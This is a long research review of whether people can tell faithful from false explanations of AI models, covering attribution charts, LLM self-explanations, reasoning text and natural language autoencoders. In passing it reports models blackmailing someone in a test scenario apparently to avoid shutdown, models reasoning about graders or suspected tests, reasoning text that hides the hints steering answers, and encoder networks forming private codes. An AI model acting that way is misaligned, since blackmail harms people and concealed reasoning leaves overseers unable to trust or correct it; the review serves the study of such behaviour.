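In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested data scientists, who, unlike law students, are trained in how models work. The data scientists used two popular tools for explaining models. Both tools chart how much each fact about a person contributes to a prediction, in this case whether the person had a high income.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use the tools to look for problems with the data and the model. To create one of the six problems, the researchers had changed the recorded age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. One participant who accepted the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems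 but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether people would notice a false account. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the facts with the least influence appeared to have the most. Both groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable.

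Participants were less confident in the model when they saw the rearranged charts. When a chart showed the model relying on odd facts, people seem to have doubted the model more readily than the chart. That would be a good response to a genuine chart, but the rearranged charts misrepresented what the model relied on. Despite their doubts, people who saw rearranged charts were about as willing to deploy the model as those who saw genuine ones. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of ratings favoured deployment.

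Although all participants had access to a tutorial, no more than 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the score on any of the three types of chart represented. For each type, around half showed no understanding of it. One of the tools was easier to read, and its users were more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong.

People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who said they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). These analyses suggest that experience makes people more cautious. But they combined people who saw genuine charts with those who saw rearranged ones, so they don't show that experience helps people tell a true account from a false one.

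### False explanations seen alone and side by side

In most of these studies, each person saw only one kind of explanation. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether comparing explanations would help. They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters choosing headlines with the help of AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the headlines and various kinds of explanation. For some responses, the researchers had asked it for "a completely fake explanation" of how it chose the headline.

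When people rated responses one at a time, the kind of explanation had no detectable effect on their ratings. They mostly agreed that each response made sense and that they trusted the assistant, with average ratings close to 4 out of 5. But when they ranked several responses to the same article by trustworthiness, they put the fake explanations clearly below the ordinary ones. They still preferred a fake explanation to a mere claim that the response had involved a lot of thought.

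This suggests that people can notice differences that their separate ratings do not show, but it is less clear that they were noticing falsehood. The researchers made one set of fake explanations by having GPT-3.5 refer to unrelated articles, so readers only had to see that those articles were irrelevant. No one checked that the ordinary explanations were faithful, either. GPT-3.5 also wrote those on request, and Sharma and colleagues list this as a key limitation. In addition, some explanation always ranks first, even if every one in the set is false.

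### Predicting language models from their explanations

Apart from the headline study, these experiments used small models, and the explanations were mostly rules, charts or highlighted words. Large language models can explain themselves in prose, and recent evidence suggests that these explanations do contain information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five language models, several of them also among the 18, then predicted the original model's answer for a case that differed in no more than two facts, both with and without the explanation.

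The paper measures how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent achieves a third of the possible improvement. Explanations from all 18 models helped, achieving 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement, or 4 to 11 percentage points.

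This is the best evidence so far against dismissing such explanations as mere rationalisation, but it is weaker evidence that the models were reporting on their own workings. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations by a different model that had reached the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's. The difference was smaller for the other four families of models, though it always favoured a model's own explanation. Another model, with no access to the original model's internal workings, could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Models may apply similar criteria to these questions, in which case another model's explanation could be accurate as well as useful.

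Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

Randomness explains some of the failure to predict models, but not most of it. A model can give different answers to the same question, so Herrewijnen and colleagues caution against treating a single run as conclusive evidence about faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew one model's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 78 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent they measured.

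The predictors in that study were all AI systems, and people seem to benefit much less. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Each accuracy figure covers about 700 predictions, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. The paper's conclusion that explanations improved people's accuracy is stronger than these figures support. The study had no comparison group, so some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time.

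Language models acting as judges in the same study gained 15 to 32 points on average from the explanations. Their predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, so results from AI judges are a poor guide to what people would learn.

The volunteers' notes suggest why explanations sometimes misled them. They predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

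In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth separated fluency from content, again using an AI to make the predictions. They identified the sentence in a passage that had most influenced a model's answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template improved predictions of the model's other answers by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence, predictions improved by only about 2 points, perhaps because the rewrite left out useful detail.

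Post-hoc explanations improved predictions of a model's answers by 3 to 4 points, and step-by-step reasoning improved them by 18 to 24. People seem to have the opposite impression of which is more helpful. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, readers said a one-sided post-hoc explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer far more often than they said this of its reasoning text. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. Reasoning text also helped people predict the answers of models that hadn't written it. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by about 18.

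### Whether a high rating expresses belief

Someone who gives a false explanation a high rating may only mean that it is clear. If so, these studies would be weak evidence about whether people believe false accounts, and the endorsement test might work better if people were asked directly whether a translation is correct. How serious this objection is depends on what question the raters answered in each study.

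It applies most strongly to the study by Sharma and colleagues. Participants rated their agreement with the statements "This response makes sense", "This response actively helps me decide on a final headline" and "I trust this assistant". A person could agree with all three while believing that the explanation was invented, particularly if the headline was good. In the ranking task, participants judged trustworthiness, which may partly explain why the result was different.

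Kaur and colleagues asked people how confident they were that they understood the charts and, separately, how confident they were that the explanations were reasonable. People could therefore report clarity in the first rating, but "reasonable" is still ambiguous. It could mean that a chart was a believable description of the model or that it was a sensible kind of chart to draw. Hase and Bansal asked whether the explanation showed why the system produced its output, and told students to rate it on that basis, so their question is harder to read as one about clarity. But students had no way to check the reasons shown, and may have given high ratings to any that were easy to follow.

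The objection does not work against the bail study, where students said whether they would deploy the model. A clear explanation that mentioned race and gender persuaded almost nobody, so the students were responding to the explanation's description of the model. Their decision had no real consequences, but it depended on believing that description. The objection also does not explain why Hong and Roth's volunteers, who rated their confidence in a specific prediction about what GPT-4 would answer, became much more confident but hardly any more accurate.

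## Whether readers can tell how a model used its written reasoning

Reasoning text seems to offer a closer view of a model than a post-hoc explanation does, because the model writes it before the answer and uses it as input for everything that follows. Palod and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept correct exam answers when shown this text, but people can accept an answer without knowing how the model reached it. To understand a model through its reasoning text, a reader must know at least which sentences affected which others.

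### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can tell. They first had to establish the correct answers by experimenting on the models. By their definition, a later sentence causally depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier sentence, and nothing else, makes the model write something with a different meaning in the later sentence's place:

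*s*ₑ → *s*ₜ if and only if *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*ₑ)

Here *q* is the problem, *s*ₑ is the earlier sentence, *s*ₜ is the later or "target" sentence, and *M* is the next sentence the model writes. The sign ≉ means two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers never removed the sentence directly before the target, since the model would probably write it again.

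The researchers set the models to choose the most likely continuation every time, so that random variation could not change the text. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. They counted scores of 2 or lower out of 10 as a change in meaning and scores of 8 or higher as no change, and discarded the scores in between.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers choose between four earlier sentences:

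- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious source of the target sentence. Removing C, a filler remark, led the model to begin its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Removing B made no such difference, presumably because the problem also gives the length of a sprint.

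### A story that readers share

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 such questions. The reasoning text came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school arithmetic problems. Each question had one correct option, and a hint showed how the target sentence would begin if that option were missing. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and the top scorers earned a bonus.

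| Answers | Correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, all questions | 29.0% | 1.23 |
| Individual answers, DeepSeek-R1's text | 37.8% | 1.82 |
| Individual answers, Qwen3's text | 20.9% | 0.79 |
| Most popular answer, all questions | 40% | 2.0 |
| Most popular answer, where at least half agreed | 40% | 2.0 |

The likelihood ratio here compares how often people chose the correct sentence with how often, on average, they chose each of the three incorrect ones. Guessing would give a ratio of 1 and 25 per cent correct answers. Nobody got more than 48 per cent right.

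The difference between the two models is large, but each model's score is based on about 25 questions. The paper's tests account for differences between participants but not between questions, so the models' scores may differ because Qwen3's questions were harder.

None of education, experience with AI, scientific background, time spent on a question, or how well people expected to do made a detectable difference. However, everyone had a degree, so the education comparison was between bachelor's and master's degrees.

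On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen if they were guessing. Their shared choice was right on 10 of those 25 questions, or 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 23 to 59 per cent. The abstract gives 42 per cent, but no whole number out of 25 produces that figure.

Pooling judgements helped only a little because people's mistakes were not independent. Many participants read the same explanation into the text and so made the same mistakes, which adding more readers like them would not correct. If participants had erred independently, each with a 29 per cent chance of being right on every question and wrong answers spread evenly over the other options, the most popular answer would have been right slightly more than half the time, and a larger panel would have done better still.

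The questions most people got wrong suggest two sources of error. In one question, the model works out how many sheep three cities have, and the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4. Most people chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The model repeats the Charleston fact just before the target, so removing the first mention would make no difference. Here a careful reader could have noticed the repetition.

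In another question, the model calculates the price of some glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price. The correct answer was the text's opening remark, "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. Without that remark, the model went straight to stating the total. A reader could not have worked this out from the meaning of the text.

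In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues later suggested why such connections might exist. They imagine someone who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each loss. This person might do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or use a private code. A program could also calculate the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 but store each number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. It would still get the right answer, but the stored numbers would mislead anyone who took them at face value. On this view, reasoning text stores what the model needs to continue and does not have to describe what it has done.

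The analogy shows how text can help a model and mislead a reader. But the deletion experiment doesn't show that models use a private code, because "Okay, let's see" may just set a hesitant tone that makes a later "Wait" more likely.

### How far the result extends

Deleting a single sentence is a crude test of influence. If a model states a fact twice, removing either mention may change nothing, even though the model uses the fact. Because the models always chose the most likely continuation, a deletion that only slightly shifted the probabilities could replace one sentence with another and count as a complete change. The new sentence may also have little effect on the answer. Without the filler remark, the model working on James's sprints might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and reached the same total.

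Other researchers avoid some of these problems by having the model continue its reasoning many times from the same point. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures how much more often a later sentence appears when the model keeps an earlier one than when it writes something else there. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) also checked whether the removed idea came back later in the text. They studied a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. When they replaced a sentence without checking whether its idea returned, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences planning the blackmail mattered more, and statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would very likely have taken as the motive,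 had almost no effect.

Using a language model to judge changes in meaning seems a smaller problem. Such judgements can be unreliable. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that the share of texts a model judge classed as silently ignoring an error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on how they worded its instructions. But Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked for a simpler judgement, discarded the unclear cases, and found no mistakes when they checked 200 sentences by hand.

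A more serious limitation is that the arithmetic was easy. Jia and Mu changed one step in a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. On problems from the same collection of school arithmetic, the model then reached a wrong answer only 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.3 per cent for general-knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent for a set of harder reasoning tasks. When they altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, the figure was 64.5 per cent. If a model can solve a problem almost regardless of what it has written, the links between its sentences may mostly reflect phrasing. On hard problems, the links might follow the argument more closely and readers might identify them better, but nobody has tested this with people.

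Experiments with AI readers suggest that some of the difficulty would remain. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue 50 times from each step of their reasoning, mostly on competition mathematics, and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. One solution included two remarks that sound equally important. The chance of reaching the final answer didn't change after the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up, but rose from about 52 to 94 per cent after it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

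Participants in the human study never learned whether their answers were right, so practice with feedback might have improved their scores, for example by teaching them to look for repeated facts. Du and colleagues' results give some idea of the limits of such training, because they trained models on measured examples to find the steps that mattered. In solutions with wrong answers, 55 to 60 per cent of the trained models' most confident choices were correct, close to the best that the noisy measurements allowed. In solutions with right answers, only 8 to 16 per cent were correct, compared with a possible 72 per cent. Such steps made up only about 2 per cent of the text, so the models had learned something, but they missed most of them.

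The information that readers can't find in a model's written reasoning may be in its internal states. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from the text whether a reasoning model could have done without a given step. Gemini was right at most 60 per cent of the time, while a probe that used the reasoning model's activations was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The comparison may favour the probe, because the researchers also used signals from inside the model to decide which steps were important. Still, the result is a reason to expect more from studying a model's internal states than from reading its text more carefully.

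### Noticing errors in reasoning text

Readers who cannot tell how a model used its text may still be able to check whether the text makes sense. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short solutions by GPT-5, some with a planted error. In plain step-by-step solutions, people located 95.5 per cent of the errors and reported errors in only 7.7 per cent of correct solutions. They agreed much less about which step led most directly to the answer. When the solution set out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1 per cent of the errors.

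People did much worse when the topic was moral judgement. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then left some texts unaltered and planted one error in each of the others. They deleted a sentence on which the verdict depended, rewrote a sentence to contradict an earlier one, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Half of the verdicts matched the label in an existing collection of moral scenarios.

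| Reasoning text | People who reported an error | When the verdict matched the label | When it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 1.39 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.73 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.51 |

For the likelihood ratio, an answer of "no error" counts as an endorsement of the text. The ratio is the share of people who found no error in unaltered text divided by the share who found none in text with a given kind of error. Missing steps were the hardest to notice, perhaps because readers filled them in without realising or thought them too obvious to state. They were also the most common fault in the reasoning the researchers examined from six current models.

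People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who had read unaltered text (4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the error agreed less (3.30). Park and colleagues caution that this does not show that agreement makes people inattentive, since noticing an error could equally make someone doubt the verdict.

The researchers controlled which verdict people saw, and more people reported errors when the verdict went against the label, even in unaltered text. The gap in error reports between contradictory and unaltered text barely changed, at 55 points when the verdict went against the label and 51 when it matched. So a verdict that most people would reject seems to make readers more suspicious of every kind of text without making them much better at finding errors. However, some of their complaints about unaltered text may have been fair,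 since reasoning towards an unpopular verdict may be weaker even without a planted error.

A confident tone also reduced reports of errors, to 40.5 per cent from 50.4 per cent with a hedged tone. These averages seem to include unaltered text, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

All of these planted errors are faults in the argument, which a reader can find by checking the text against itself, the problem or the picture. But reasoning text can also leave out what drove the answer. Macar and colleagues found that a hint about a professor's opinion could steer a model's reasoning towards the suggested answer without the text mentioning the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that reasoning text also left out important causes when no hints were planted. The final answer may reveal even less. In *Lie to Me* (2026), about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts acknowledged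 a hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers users would see.

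## Descriptions of a model's internal states in plain English

Probes can find information in a model's activations that its written reasoning does not reveal, but each probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) introduced a more open-ended method, which turns an activation into a short passage of English. These passages are the closest existing match to the translations that people judge in the endorsement test.

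Auditors already use plain-English descriptions of a model's internal states. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers who examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 during its training used such descriptions to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

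### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a piece of writing. The researchers give the model under study (the target model) some text and record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

A copy of the target model, called the activation verbaliser, then receives a fixed prompt to describe this activation. In the prompt, the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser writes four or five snippets about the activation.

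A second copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It reads the description, without seeing the original text or the activation, and produces a list of numbers of the same length as the activation. Training makes the two lists match as closely as possible by minimising

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

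The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The denominator is the error from always guessing *h̄*, the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. The idea is that if another network can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activation. However, the loss only compares lists of numbers and does not check whether the description is true.

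### Where the fluent English comes from

The loss doesn't require readable text either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the target model, training was unstable, and in some runs the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

They therefore began with supervised training, giving Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude saw the text but not the activations, so its answers were mostly summaries, with some guesses about what would come next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. During the later joint training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from the word choices it had learned at this stage. The summaries and the penalty make the descriptions fluent, so their fluency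 is not evidence that they are accurate.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested what happens when the starting summaries are wrong. They trained one autoencoder normally on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly available model, and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many claims in each autoencoder's descriptions were accurate about the source text.

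| Starting summaries | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though nearly everything in its summaries was false. This may be partly because the summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to interpret.

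Joint training removes some kinds of nonsense. Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. They used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data, so larger autoencoders may be more accurate.

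*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that the two networks developed private codes. Dingeto trained them on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which the correct description of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor benefited little from this wording, which suggests that its meaning was specific to the two networks trained together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This reduced the FVE only slightly, so they found little evidence of codes.

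### Accurate themes and false details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and accuracy of the descriptions separately, using four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. In the usefulness test, an AI judge read a description without the source text, answered questions about the source, such as its topic or tense, and picked its true continuation from ten options. In the accuracy test, the judge compared every claim in the description with the source.

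| Target model | Questions about the source answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can do well on the first two measures and badly on the third because a reader can learn the gist even when the details are wrong. In one example, the source text explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell, but conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name. Larger models show the same pattern. In figures Zhang and Turner cite for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64 per cent of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28 per cent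 of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about other details.

Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders for three models with Anthropic's method. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. The correlation between FVE and an index combining these two faults was between 0.78 and 0.96. Since both rise during training, this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their autoencoders.

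At least part of the rise can be avoided. The ordinary reward depends only on the average of all the activations that would fit a description. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down. A description that narrows these to left or right is informative, but it earns no extra reward because the average is zero with or without it. Lek and colleagues replaced this with a reward that accounts for the whole range of possible activations. The descriptions remained about as useful, and 61 to 73 per cent of their claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84 per cent under the ordinary reward.

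These percentages measure agreement with the source text, but a claim the text does not support may still be true of the activation. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian even before the message mentioned vodka, the first plausible hint of Russian. A judge who saw only the text would have to mark the claim that the user spoke Russian as unsupported. Yet the claim was probably a good description of what the model represented, since the researchers later found faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

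Lek and colleagues left out claims about the model's hidden computation and about future text, because these cannot be checked against the source. The figure of 76 to 93 per cent therefore does not cover the claims that matter most to the endorsement test. It does show that the verbaliser readily produces claims worded as fact without good grounds. Two of the invented surnames resemble "Grizzell", so the activation may have contained imprecise information about the name, but the description presented guesses as facts.

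Some descriptions reveal information that a model has but cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. It was more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the original text, for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question. This is a small, checkable case of eliciting latent knowledge. But accuracy about a book's period fell after the first 100 training steps, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones in a short final phase of training, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

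### Identifying a state without describing what it does

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstruction score would be the wrong test even if the descriptions contained fewer errors. The paper's example is a two-part description of an activation. The first part is that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score, and replacing it with something false might not either.

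On this view, a description can identify an activation without explaining its role, just as a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up without knowing what he did. Šekrst and Geld accept that words about the role can affect the reconstruction, but the score depends only on how close the reconstruction is to the original numbers, not on whether the words are true.

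Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. This suggests that the reconstructor can check claims to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score measures closeness to the right topic. All the deleted claims were about the source text, so the experiment did not test claims about what an activation does.

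Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them, using descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. Replacing the claim made a detectable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist, since it held up when the descriptions were paraphrased but became much worse when Dingeto hid the content words.

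*Would this change your answer?* tested the descriptions on a task close to simulatability. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder did not improve Claude's predictions for either of the two models studied. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered. So the descriptions may identify what is in an activation fairly well while rarely explaining what it does.

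A good reconstruction score gives little reason to believe a description of a state's role, so such descriptions need a separate test. This evidence does not show that they are usually false.

### Testing a description by changing the model

One such test is to intervene on the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. Šekrst and Geld's example is an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers suppressed an internal feature they believed represented Texas and put one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had misunderstood the feature, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

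Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder for a similar test. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

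Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break and let the model continue writing. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The change succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

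This is good evidence that the activation affects the rhyme and that the description's words correspond to something the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because the reconstructor may turn "mouse" into numbers that make the model write about mice whatever it had been planning. A stricter test would make the same edit to a description that wrongly mentioned a rabbit. If the model switched to "mouse" just as often, the edit would work whether or not the description was true.

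A second experiment partly answers this objection. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change to the activation. The edit did not simply insert the answer the researchers were looking for. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and they could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

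Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the model's choice, but they do not accept Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' suggestion that it was the model's "belief" about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards even numbers, might respond to the edit in the same way.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers use these descriptions to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned tests more often when the model was being tested, and tended to mention them less when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But a state that only reflected how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern, and no one can observe the model's belief directly to tell which explanation is right.

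Šekrst and Geld propose making intervention a routine check. Auditors would edit the part of a description that concerns an activation's role. If the reconstruction did not change, they would mark that part as unverified. If the reconstruction changed, they would use the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changed as expected.

### Random networks as a control

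A method can also produce convincing descriptions of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard statistical methods, the researchers found activity in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

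The paper demonstrates the same problem with a language model whose weights were random. A probe could still use the untrained model's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. Even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives, so the probe can learn which words go with which label. The paper also cites work that found apparently meaningful components in random networks using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that researchers can label.

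As a remedy, the paper recommends applying the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Only results that clearly exceed those from the random network count as evidence about what the trained network has learned. The paper calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. Other controls randomise a single part of the network or use a version from early in training, which helps to show where a result comes from.

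There appears to be no published test of natural language autoencoders on random networks. The closest is *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a forum post that uses random numbers as a baseline. That baseline can help show whether a reconstruction contains information about an activation, but not whether the information reflects anything the model learned. For a proper control, researchers would pass real text through an untrained network and use a trained language model to describe the activations. If those descriptions were as accurate about the text as descriptions of a trained network's activations, accuracy would be weak evidence of what the target model knows.

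Some of these descriptions may well reveal little about the model's internal states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) studied other methods that use a language model to describe activations. On some of the tasks researchers use to evaluate these methods, reconstructing the input text from the activation and answering from that text worked about as well. The model writing the description can also draw on its own knowledge of the world, so a true statement may come from that model and not from the one it describes.

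### Missing evidence from human readers

No published study appears to have asked people to judge whether these descriptions are true of a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 descriptions by hand to validate an automated grader, but they judged only whether each description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Lek and colleagues and Zhang and Turner relied on AI judges.

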